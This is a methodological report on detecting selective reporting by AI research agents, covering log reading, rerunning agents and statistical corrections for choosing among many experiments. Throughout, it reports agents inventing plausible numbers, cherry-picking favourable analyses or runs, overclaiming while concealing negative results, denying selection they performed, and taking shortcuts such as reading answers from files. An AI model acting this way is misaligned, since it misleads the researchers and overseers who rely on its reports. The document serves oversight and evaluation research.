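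Slanted instructions can also lead agents to invent results, which a log would expose. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents first reported, correctly, that they couldn't complete an analysis. When given instructions that favoured the published finding, the same agents filled the gaps with plausible numbers based on values in the original paper.

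A log should therefore include the user's requests, because the pressure to report selectively may come from a person. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) gives examples from an agent that helps people analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" The team that runs the agent now audits completed sessions for such requests, and for cases where the agent itself proposed searching across metrics or time periods for a significant result. A log of only the agent's calls would show that it tried several time windows, but not why.

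### Measuring selection by rerunning the agent

Current agents select results even when nobody tells them which result to find. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result in 54 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with the 5 per cent expected from a single test fixed in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88 per cent. The request encourages agents to search for a significant result, so these rates don't apply to every kind of task, but people often put open research questions to agents in similar terms.

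Gunsilius and colleagues also measured how strongly an agent's choice depends on the results. After the agent has chosen an analysis, they draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's final code on each, to see where that analysis looks favourable. They also give each subsample to a fresh run of the agent and record whether it chooses the same analysis again. The measure is a ratio:

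λ = (share of favourable subsamples in which the agent chooses the analysis) / (share of all subsamples in which it does)

Suppose an agent studying the minimum wage reports an effect on teenagers. When it repeats the analysis on 100 subsamples, it chooses teenagers again in 20 of them, a rate of 0.20. The effect on teenagers looks strong in 25 of the subsamples, and the agent chooses teenagers in 10 of those, a rate of 0.40. λ is the ratio of the second rate to the first, 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. An agent that chose its analysis without regard to the results would have a λ of about 1. Gunsilius and colleagues use λ to correct the reported significance level.

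On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis. On the immigration question that Alizadeh and colleagues used, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to limit its search. Some agents selected their results strongly while claiming that they had not, so a reviewer shouldn't accept an agent's assurance in the log as evidence.

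The result for GPT-6-Luna is compatible with the stable estimates that Alizadeh and colleagues found, because the two studies used different models and measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates in a run, whereas λ concerns the one analysis that the agent puts forward. An agent could produce the same spread of estimates every time and still put forward whichever came out best.

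Gunsilius and colleagues call their method a replay, but in this report's terms it combines replaying the final code with rerunning the investigation on new data. A log supplies only the code, so a reviewer also needs the original agent with its settings and prompt, and enough money to run it many times.

### Prompts, metrics and components in place of test scores

Interpretability experiments often have no test set. An agent might patch all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts, pick the head with the largest effect, and report the effect on the same 100 prompts. A researcher then has no separate test score to invert. The auditor's instructions in Luo and colleagues' study would also be much less useful. Three of the four rules for spotting selective reporting refer to training or validation scores, for example by asking whether the test score is suspiciously higher than both. The fourth,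 about reporting the best of several runs, would apply more or less unchanged. The detection rate for interpretability logs may therefore be lower than the 67 per cent in the study, even with a better auditor.

The inverted design could be adapted to the invented patching example, in which head 9.9 had an effect of 1.3 with one second prompt and 2.6 with another. A researcher could show an agent a finished log with both results, then show a fresh copy of the agent the same log with the two numbers swapped. If the agent preferred the same second prompt both times, it was probably choosing based on the prompt itself. If its preference followed the larger number, it was selecting on the result. The researcher would also have to shuffle the order of the entries, because Agent Laboratory often took whatever came first. The same test would work for a choice between logits and probabilities.

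Components are a slightly different case, because the purpose of the search may be to find the one with the largest effect. In the study by Tan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 tested about 80 features per concept, and it was not improper to submit the best. The problem arises if the agent then reports the winning score as though it were an independent measurement. Researchers can avoid this by building a separate test set. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude received the weights of two language models, one of them trained to go along with users' suggestions, and named attention heads where the difference showed. Claude could examine attention patterns only on texts it wrote itself, in at most 15 calls. The check then used 200 prompts that Claude had never seen. A head counted as verified if its attention to the user's suggestion was at least 0.10 higher,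 and at least twice as large, in the suggestible model. Claude could not have picked a head for its score on those prompts, however many heads it had considered. The check covers only where the head attends, not whether it causes the model to agree.

The gap between estimates and verdicts applies to interpretability with little adaptation, since interpretability reports also summarise a set of effects as a claim about a mechanism. For example, the agent whose indirect-object circuit scored −4.2 per cent still claimed support for the hypothesis it was testing, although it had no known instruction to favour that hypothesis.

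A reviewer could also rerun the agent on random subsets of the prompts. Gunsilius and colleagues need to decide whether two runs chose the same analysis, which is fairly clear for a regression on data about teenagers. Two circuits, however, may share 20 of 26 heads, so a reviewer would have to fix in advance how much overlap counts as the same finding. λ could change considerably depending on that threshold.

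## What full records of agent runs show about omitted results

The experiments in the previous section altered an agent's results or instructions to see whether its report changed. Other researchers have let agents work undisturbed and then read the full records of their runs. Two such studies from August 2026, both of which included Claude Opus 4.8 among the agents, seem to contradict each other. One found overclaiming in 78 per cent of 800 runs, while the other found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

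### Eight hundred runs read by an AI judge

AutoResearchEval is the collection of runs behind *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. A team led by the company Prentis AI built 100 tasks from published papers in seven sciences, including biology, physics and medicine, but not interpretability. In 70 tasks, the agent received the field's existing view and an unresolved question, but not the paper's answer. The other 30 gave it a score to improve. Eight agents attempted every task once, with a four-hour limit per task, and made about 73,000 tool calls in total.

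The judge was Claude Opus 5, working as an agent with a command line. It had each run's log and delivered files, along with the task's reference data, and it could rerun parts of the code. It had to cite a log line, a file or an exact value for every fault it reported. In a second pass, a model matched each fault to one of 45 failure patterns.

Three experts labelled 50 of the runs to validate the judge. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The judge scored 0.75 against the experts on individual patterns and 0.83 on four broad groups of patterns. A simpler judge that read only the transcript, in one pass, scored 0.53 on individual patterns. It identified 63.5 per cent of what the experts found, compared with 80.7 per cent for the judge that could open the files.

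| Pattern | All 800 runs | Claude Opus 4.8 (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found in self-review but left in the conclusion | 82.5% | 84% |
| Overclaiming with concealed negative results | 78.1% | 86% |
| Claims that no run supports | 60.5% | 49% |
| Invented results | 15.6% | 3% |

The pattern in the second row combines two faults, exaggerating findings and concealing negative results or failed attempts, but the judge also applied it where the agent had concealed very little. In the paper's example, DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two object detectors, which scored 0.015 and 0.150 on a measure where a usable detector needs well over 0.5. The agent's headline was a 9.8-fold improvement. That is misleading, since neither detector worked, but the agent acknowledged in its summary file that both scores were low. The 78.1 per cent therefore includes cases where the agent exaggerated its findings but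 hid little, and the paper gives no separate figure for hiding results.

In one of Opus 4.8's runs, the agent calculated an energy difference of 2.0 kilocalories per mole between two mirror-image forms of a molecular arrangement, against exactly zero in a control, and called the difference robust in its conclusion. In its self-review, however, it wrote that the control had to come out at zero because of how it had sampled the arrangements. It also wrote that single calculations varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole, more than four times the effect, and that one random seed had given the opposite sign.

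The task instructions probably contributed to this. Agents had to finish the report, reread it as a sceptical reviewer and append a review identifying its weakest point. The instructions included no step for repairing the report afterwards, although they did call for a hedged conclusion if the evidence was weak. An agent that followed the steps in order could easily leave the abstract unchanged and add a serious criticism below it. These cases are failures of emphasis more than omissions, because someone who read to the end would find the flaw.

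The judge's instructions may have raised all of these rates. It had to find 25 to 40 distinct issues in a typical run. A checking program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28, and the judge then had to add at least five more. There were exceptions for runs with little to analyse, and the judge also had to describe each agent's real strengths, but the quota still gave it a reason to report small matters as faults.

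The validation figures are somewhat reassuring. The experts confirmed 85.4 per cent of the patterns that the judge reported in the 50 runs, and the judge caught 80.7 per cent of the patterns that the experts found, so it reported about 5 per cent fewer than they did. But the experts used the same rubric as the judge, and the team had refined the rubric's definitions on those 50 runs over five rounds of labelling. The paper also doesn't report agreement for each pattern separately, so readers can't tell how accurate the judge was on overclaiming.

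### Contradictions in the agents' own files

The researchers conclude that evidence of most of the failures was already in the agent's run directory. In 72.1 per cent of runs, the code differed from the method in the report, and in 77.5 per cent the conclusion didn't follow from the outputs. The runs they studied include the one in which GPT-5-mini reported a figure of 596 picojoules that its own results file contradicted.

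Some of the contradictions involve an agent choosing among several results. GLM-5.2 trained a classifier to detect attacks on computer networks, then sent 128 sets of thresholds and predictions to the scoring service and kept the thresholds with the best accuracy on the hidden test data. The final score alone would look like a single measurement, but the submissions file contained all 128 attempts.

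In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to detect slips in synthetic data, reported that no model exceeded 85 per cent accuracy, and concluded that this refuted its hypothesis. Its log shows that accuracy had reached 100 per cent in an earlier version of the experiment, before the agent made the slips much smaller and so harder to detect. In its discussion, the agent considered whether the synthetic data might be too hard, but dismissed the idea. A reviewer with only the final code could reproduce the 85 per cent ceiling without learning that it depended on a setting the agent had changed.

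The files can also show that reported work was never done. One report described a catalogue of 44 statements from historical texts as a robustness check, but no code or data for the catalogue existed. An automatic grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave that run full marks.

Claims that no run supports appeared in 46 of Claude Sonnet 5's 100 runs and in 77 of Qwen3.7-Max's, and counts of invented results ranged from 3 to 36. The paper nevertheless says that unsupported claims occur at nearly the same rate in all eight systems, and it argues that stronger models are unlikely to eliminate them. Opus 4.8 had the fewest faults overall but the second-highest rate of overclaiming, so an agent may improve in the rest of its work without describing its findings more accurately.

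The researchers suggest that when an agent judges a result uninterpretable in its own review, software could hold back the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. This would work only for problems that appear in the record. If an agent never considers a second hypothesis, its files contain nothing to compare with the first.

### Six days on two unpublished questions

The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), comes from a project called CRUX. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The first was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits through changes to its weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate, and the agent could use that model's gradients and internal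 activations. Each run had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate GPU budget. The two papers' original authors graded the agent's papers and rejected both.

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Both agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when experiments failed. In the personality run, the agent tested a rival steering method with an equal training budget, and the result overturned its draft's main claim. Near the deadline, it spent nine hours on a new method that failed, and it recorded the failure. In the tabular run, a replication briefly seemed to reverse the paper's negative finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

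This surprised many of the people involved. Before the runs, 7 of the 11 coauthors who answered a survey question predicted that an agent would cherry-pick results or keep testing until something looked significant.

The logs include five cases where subagents, which the main agent starts for smaller jobs, invented or misreported results. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work. It caught all five cases before the final draft and was right to leave those results out. A reviewer counting results that were in the log but missing from the paper would have to recognise these five as corrections.

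Kirgis and colleagues also gave the tabular question to GPT-5.6 Sol, in different software. That agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding too.

The graders' reviews are more critical of the conclusions. For the tabular question, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, lead author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap", but praised the agent's paper for its honesty and thorough list of limitations. An interpretability agent would make the same mistake if it ablated six of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, saw no effect and reported that no head mattered, even though every number in its report would match its log.

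David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought its results reflected choices made after the fact. The five personality traits appeared hand-picked, and the findings did not extend to a set of ten. Africa could make this criticism because the paper included the test on ten traits.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Kirgis and colleagues would have counted a paper as reward hacking only if it deceived its reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their collaborators objected that settling early on a negative result was a similar fault. AutoResearchEval's patterns are far broader. Its judge would probably have flagged the tabular paper for a conclusion that went beyond the evidence, and perhaps for overclaiming, even though the agent concealed nothing.

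The most common failure in AutoResearchEval also occurred in the CRUX runs. In the tabular run, a subagent reviewing the finished paper wrote that a null result over six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage". Nguyen made essentially the same criticism of the submitted version. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the review subagents never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing claims and adding caveats. In their final reports, both agents also cited the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers as important context, although the other reviewers had been much harsher. This emphasis was selective, but it concerned the paper's reception rather than its data.

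The two sets of findings are largely compatible. Opus 4.8 seems to overstate its conclusions fairly often and to invent or hide results much less often. It invented results in 3 of 100 runs in AutoResearchEval, which fits what the CRUX team saw.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the remaining gap. AutoResearchEval's agents had four hours and wrote their review last, and the team acknowledges that time pressure may have contributed to some failures. The CRUX agents had days to act on criticism and spent less than half of their model budget. They were also explicitly told to check their subagents' results and seek repeated reviews. These safeguards could have prevented misreporting that the same model would have missed in a shorter run. Neither study varied its instructions, so their effect is unknown.

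AutoResearchEval also asked for a one-sentence finding that resolves the open question, which leaves little room for an inconclusive answer. CRUX required its agents to produce a paper, with no option to abstain. Kirgis and colleagues think this may have encouraged the negative-results paper in the tabular run. An agent that has to produce a paper can drop a failed claim and still deliver something publishable if it makes the failure sound general enough to be interesting.

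Claude Opus 5 had a quota of faults to find, so it could have reported too many. The CRUX team had no quota but could have missed some. It doesn't report how often its reading would catch a hidden result, and it admits that log analysis involves discretion. When the study came out, the team's logs from the tabular run were still private because the original paper was still private, so outsiders could check only one of the two main runs.

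The main limitation of the CRUX result is its small sample. If agents hid results in half of all such runs, two main runs would both be clean a quarter of the time. Even if they did so in 75 per cent of runs, both would be clean about one time in 16. Two pilot runs and the GPT-5.6 Sol run bring the total to five, but the pilots used Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, and the team describes them in much less detail.

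A direct comparison would take fairly little work. People could read Opus 4.8's 100 runs in AutoResearchEval, which are public, and record concealment separately from exaggeration. The AutoResearchEval judge, with its quota removed, could also analyse the CRUX logs.

### Goodfire's account from interpretability

The CRUX questions are close to interpretability because both agents worked with a model's weights or activations, but neither agent had to explain a mechanism. Goodfire describes agents that did daily interpretability work, such as locating the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi. The company found them "biased toward optimism" and gives examples of three habits.

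Agents sometimes present weak or negative results as positive. One agent tested 100 inputs and, in its final write-up, emphasised the only one that showed an effect. Another described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". If half the cases are positive, flipping a coin gives an F1 of about 0.5, so the agent could have found nothing.

The second habit is taking shortcuts. When agents could not download a dataset or fix a bug, they sometimes generated synthetic data and plotted the trend they expected to see. The third is mistaking an implausibly good result, such as 100 per cent accuracy from a faulty experiment, for a breakthrough.

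A log would help with all three, but only if it is detailed enough. Suppose an agent patches head 9.9 on 100 prompts, finds an effect of 1.3 on one of them and roughly zero on the rest, and reports only the 1.3. If the log has a value for each prompt, a reviewer can see that the reported case is an exception and that the average effect is about 0.013. If the agent's code printed only the prompt with the largest effect, the log would contain the same misleading number as the report, and the reviewer would have to replay the call and save the other 99 values.

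Goodfire's account is first-hand and concerns interpretability research, but it only lists examples. Goodfire doesn't say how many runs it examined or how often each habit appeared. The models it names, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, date from 2025, and it expected many of these habits to fade as models improved. The low rate of invented results among the stronger models in AutoResearchEval suggests that some habits have faded, but Opus 4.8's 86 per cent rate for overclaiming suggests that optimistic write-ups persist.

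For interpretability, the direct evidence is Goodfire's examples and the audit by Bai and colleagues, neither of which gives a rate for omitted results. AutoResearchEval gives rates, but they come from other sciences and cover patterns that include much more than omission.

Goodfire's main remedy is a second agent that reviews the first agent's work for faults, either during the experiment or afterwards. During the experiment, it can intervene when it detects a shortcut. People still have to validate the findings, and Goodfire considers their time the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

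### What reading logs at scale requires

A few months earlier, several of the CRUX researchers had argued in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) that evaluators need to read logs routinely. Agents can reach a correct answer through a shortcut. For example, some agents that had to reproduce a figure read the answer from a text file instead of running the script. Low scores can also be misleading. On a test of airline customer service, the paper found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50 per cent how often agents could complete a task in all five of five attempts.

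The paper divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. Readers need the inputs to judge omitted results because they show what the agent had to report. Submitting one feature out of 80 is proper if the agent was told to find the best one, but would look suspicious if it was told to report every feature that responded to the concept. The outputs should include the grader's instructions and decision along with the agent's answer, since the grader may be at fault.

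Kirgis and colleagues also argue that the purpose of an analysis determines how much proof it needs. If the aim is to find rare incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, the search should mainly avoid misses, because people can easily check each alarm by hand. Estimating how common a fault is requires knowing the rates of both misses and false alarms. The CRUX team's finding of no hidden experiments depends on the search not having missed any.

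A rate like 78.1 per cent therefore needs its own validation. In a sample of 50 runs, the judge would flag about 39 for overclaiming. If experts confirmed 33 of those, about 85 per cent of the flags would be correct, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 70 to 93 per cent. The experts would also have to examine the 11 unflagged runs to estimate how much overclaiming the judge had missed, but so small a sample would give only a rough estimate.

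A single AutoResearchEval log can exceed 4 million characters, which would take one person more than 40 hours to read at an ordinary speed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading a sample by hand before automating anything. The sample should cover runs of different lengths and results, with extra runs from rare but important categories. It should also include successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

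Simple keyword searches miss many cases. Dubois and colleagues looked for runs in which a model had refused part of a cybersecurity task by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found some refusals, but models phrased others without these words. A search for "failed" or "discarded" would similarly miss omitted results when an agent abandons an experiment without comment and starts the next one. Language models can detect a wider range of cases, but they are better at detecting explicit signs of cheating than subtle ones, and people need to check their results.

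The routine step of removing incomplete runs before the analysis would be harmful when looking for omitted results. If an agent stopped a run halfway, perhaps because the early numbers looked bad, that run may be the result missing from the report. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs in their worked example, which makes sense for measuring refusals, and they note that such decisions depend on the goal.

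For an interpretability log, software could begin the search without any judgement by listing every call and marking those that the report cites. Suppose that the report cites 30 of 200 calls. A language model could then sort the other 170 into crashes, duplicates, corrected mistakes and results that count against the report's claim. A person should check all the contrary results and a random sample of the entries labelled harmless, because the model may have mislabelled some. If the person finds nothing contrary in a sample of 60, the true share of contrary results among the entries labelled harmless is probably below 5 per cent, though a few could remain among those that nobody read.

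## How choosing among many experiments inflates a finding

After sorting a log into cited and uncited results, a reviewer still has to judge how much the agent's choice of what to cite inflated the finding. If an agent runs many noisy experiments and reports the one with the largest effect, that effect will on average be too large, even if every measurement was done correctly. How much too large depends on how noisy each experiment was and how many the agent ran, and a log can help the reviewer estimate both.

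### False positives and the largest of many effects

A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect where there is none. The chance of avoiding a false positive is 0.95 in one test and 0.95ⁿ in n independent tests. At a general level α:

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

For 20 tests at the 5 per cent level, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

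Many interpretability reports contain no significance tests, but an agent that simply picks the largest effect has the same problem. Suppose n measured effects are pure noise, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one of them falls below x. The largest falls below x only if all n do, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest effect, and its average is:

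Eₙ = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. A computer can evaluate the integral for any n.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected largest effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.24 |

In a patching experiment, most of the noise comes from the choice of prompts, since a head's effect varies from sentence to sentence. Suppose each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has an average effect of zero over all possible sentences, with a standard deviation of 1.6 logits between sentences. An average over ten sentences then has a standard error of 1.6/√10, or about 0.5 logits. The largest of 144 such averages is expected to be about 2.6 standard errors, or 1.3 logits, the same effect that head 9.9 had in the invented example. With 1,000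 sentences, the largest would be about 0.13 logits. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many prompts the agent used as well as how many heads it tried.

Selection also inflates real effects. If 20 heads all have a true effect of 0.5 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.2, the largest measured effect will be about 0.87 on average.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. If the effects of all 144 heads were pure noise, this rule would still pick out six or seven. They averaged effects over 500 prompts, and every head they detected belonged to the published circuit for indirect objects, so noise doesn't seem to have produced their results. When a few heads have large effects, they raise the standard deviation so much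 that noise rarely passes the threshold. But if an agent used the same rule on a behaviour with no important heads, it would almost certainly still find some to report.

### Counting the choices in one patching study

An agent can also choose among ways of running and measuring the same experiment. Suppose it wants to know whether the attention output of one layer of GPT-2 small helps the model choose "Mary". A modest set of options might be:

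| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Second (corrupted) prompt | Repeated name swapped; three new names; random noise added to the names | 3 |
| Type of ablation | Value from the second prompt; average over many such prompts; zero | 3 |
| Metric | Logit difference; probability; change in the whole output distribution | 3 |
| Token position | Final token; all tokens | 2 |
| Layer range | One layer; five neighbouring layers | 2 |
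| Data subset | All sentences; only those that name the recipient first; only those that name the giver first | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 324 combinations. Zero ablation doesn't use a second prompt, so 72 of the combinations are duplicates, which leaves 252 different analyses. If the layer had no effect under any of them and the agent tested each at the 5 per cent level, it should expect about 13 false positives. Whether the analyses are independent affects the chance of getting at least one false positive, but not the expected number. Repeating the study for all 12 layers would produce 3,024 results.

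Published studies differ in these ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same methods.

### How much the choices change the answer

Zhang and Nanda varied several of these options on the indirect-object task. When they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, patching missed most of the three name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names, almost every technique found all three.

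Zhang and Nanda detected a different head, 11.10, when they measured the logit difference but not when they measured probability. This head makes the correct name less likely. The corrupted prompt had already reduced the probability of that name to 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The measured drop was 0.022, which was below the threshold.

The number of layers patched together also affects the result. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patching three neighbouring MLP layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as summing the same layers' separate effects. The ratio was 1.75 for five layers and 1.59 for ten. An agent that tried all three sizes and reported the clearest peak would make the fact look more localised than the single-layer results suggest.

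Miller and colleagues studied faithfulness, which for this circuit is the share of the model's logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside it. The published figure is 87 per cent, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. For example, ablating connections between components instead of whole components raised the score, while ablating at every token position lowered it.

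Even the choice to average before or after dividing mattered. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent, but averaging the two separate percentages (75 and 200) gives 138 per cent. A researcher could reasonably report either figure as "average faithfulness".

Some of these differences are systematic. Miller and colleagues point out that zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, while an average over similar sentences preserves it. A circuit tested with zero ablation therefore has to supply that information itself. An agent that tries both methods and reports the higher score has in effect chosen the easier task, and collecting more prompts would not correct this.

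### The best of fifteen runs against human experts

Haklay and colleagues give a real example of how much the choice of run can matter. Their agent describes the heads in a known circuit, and a language model then groups the heads by function. To score a grouping without relying on human opinion, they swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much this changed the model's predictions on 40 examples. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a grouping scores well if heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups.

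For each task they ran the agent's analysis three times and grouped the results of each analysis five times, which gave 15 groupings.

| Task | Agent, mean (± standard deviation) | Agent, best | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Coloured objects | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
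| Entity tracking | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

On the acronyms task, the agent's average grouping is clearly worse than the experts', but its best grouping scores almost twice as high. Reporting only the best run would reverse the comparison. The agent's average score doesn't beat the experts' on any of the five tasks, but its best run does on three.

The best acronym score is about what the theory predicts. For 15 independent attempts, the expected largest value is 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, or −0.02 + 1.74 × 0.17 ≈ 0.28. But the 15 groupings came from only three analyses, so they were not independent. Three independent attempts would give an expected best score of about 0.12, below the experts' 0.16. On the next three tasks in the table, the best score is closer to the prediction for three attempts than to the prediction for 15.

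A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and chose no experiments also reached 0.30 on acronyms, so the best score is not evidence that the agent's own experiments helped.

Haklay and colleagues reported the means as well as the best scores. They also suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of several runs. That is reasonable for finding a good grouping, because the highest-scoring one may really be better than the others. A researcher could check whether it is by repeating the weight swaps on 40 new examples. But a claim about how well the agent usually performs should rest on the mean, because the best run is still not typical even if its result holds on new examples.

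### What the number of attempts in a log tells a reviewer

A reader with the log can count the attempts behind a score like 0.30 and estimate how much selection might have inflated it, but deciding which calls count as attempts is hard.

Most tool calls are not tests of the reported claim. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. In some, the agent only looked up a word's position in a prompt, and in others it displayed attention patterns to help it form a hypothesis. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by 6,382 would therefore set far too strict a standard for any one finding. For the acronym comparison with the experts, the number to divide by is somewhere between three and 15.

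Attempts may also depend on each other. If an agent patches one head on the same prompts and measures the result with two similar metrics, both will usually come out high or low together. For n noisy results in which every pair has correlation r, the expected largest is:

√(1 − r) × Eₙ

With 100 attempts and a correlation of 0.9 between them, the expected inflation is 0.32 × 2.51, or about 0.79 standard deviations. With three independent attempts, it is 0.85. Choosing the best of 100 variants of one experiment may therefore inflate a finding less than choosing the best of three unrelated experiments. Counting every variant as independent gives an upper limit on the inflation.

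The count can also be too low, because an agent chooses later tests after seeing earlier results. Suppose it displays the attention patterns of all 144 heads on 20 prompts, notices that head 9.9 attends strongly to "Mary", and patches only that head on the same prompts. The log contains one patch, but the agent had 144 candidates and would have patched another head if the patterns had looked different. A reviewer who counted only patches would conclude there was no selection. One way to measure such choices without counting them is the ratio λ, which Gunsilius and colleagues calculate by rerunning the agent on random subsamples.

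### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level α by the number of tests. If each of n tests has at most an α/n chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is no more than the sum of those chances, α. This holds however the tests depend on each other, but it requires a valid p-value for each test and a complete count of the tests run. For the 252 analyses above, the threshold would be 0.05/252, or about 0.0002. When tests are highly correlated, the correction will miss many real effects.

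When an agent screens many components, a few false positives may be acceptable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times α/n, and accepts it and all the smaller ones. Suppose an agent tests 144 heads and gets these six smallest p-values, which are invented:

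| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |
| 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00035 | 0.00069 |
| 3 | 0.00040 | 0.00035 | 0.00104 |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.00035 | 0.00139 |
| 5 | 0.00160 | 0.00035 | 0.00174 |
| 6 | 0.00400 | 0.00035 | 0.00208 |

Bonferroni accepts two heads and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five, provided the other 138 p-values are also above their thresholds. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or positively related, which might not be true of heads that push the answer in opposite directions. A stricter version that allows any kind of dependence divides the thresholds by about 5.55 for 144 tests and would accept only two heads.

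Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a different method of controlling false discoveries to features in Pythia-70M. The method creates a fake copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the outcome. To be selected, a feature has to predict the outcome clearly better than its copy does. The method selected 129 of 512 features as related to whether a film review was positive, with a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent.

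The paper interprets this to mean that at most 10 per cent of the 129 are false, but the guarantee covers the average over many repetitions, so this list could contain a higher share. The guarantee also depends on modelling the features' values as a joint bell curve. One of the selected features was active on only 5 per cent of the inputs, which is hard to reconcile with that model. The 512 candidates were the most active of 32,768 features, so the result does not apply to the rest.

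A feature can pass such a test and still have little effect on the model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked features by their association with the model's answers. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They disclose that they chose this example after seeing the results, and they state the rule they used to choose it. Correcting the p-values from the association tests would not have fixed the ranking, because those tests did not measure the effect of an intervention.

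An agent can also bias a result by choosing when to stop. If it tests after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops at the first significant result, its false-positive rate rises from 5 to about 19 per cent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the usual confidence interval with an "anytime" interval, which remains valid however often the agent checks the results. The anytime interval is wider. For a score between 0 and 1 after 1,000 runs, the simplest version in the paper is ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 for the simplest fixed-sample interval. A more efficient version needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments.

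The method requires a score with fixed limits and prompts drawn independently from a stated population. Asiaee also lets the evaluator concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided each result is given a weight that depends on how likely the evaluator was to choose that intervention. An agent that picks its next intervention by reasoning about the last one has no such probability to report, so software would have to make the final choice at random, with known odds.

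An agent can report all the reasonable analyses instead of correcting one result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends a table with one row per patching experiment and one column per metric, and an agent could easily run all 252 analyses on a small model. Readers could then see whether the headline figure was typical or extreme. This only works if someone draws up the list without regard to the results, since an agent could exclude a whole category of unfavourable methods as unreasonable. The analyses also have to address the same question. Averaging a zero ablation with a mean ablation would combine answers to two different questions.

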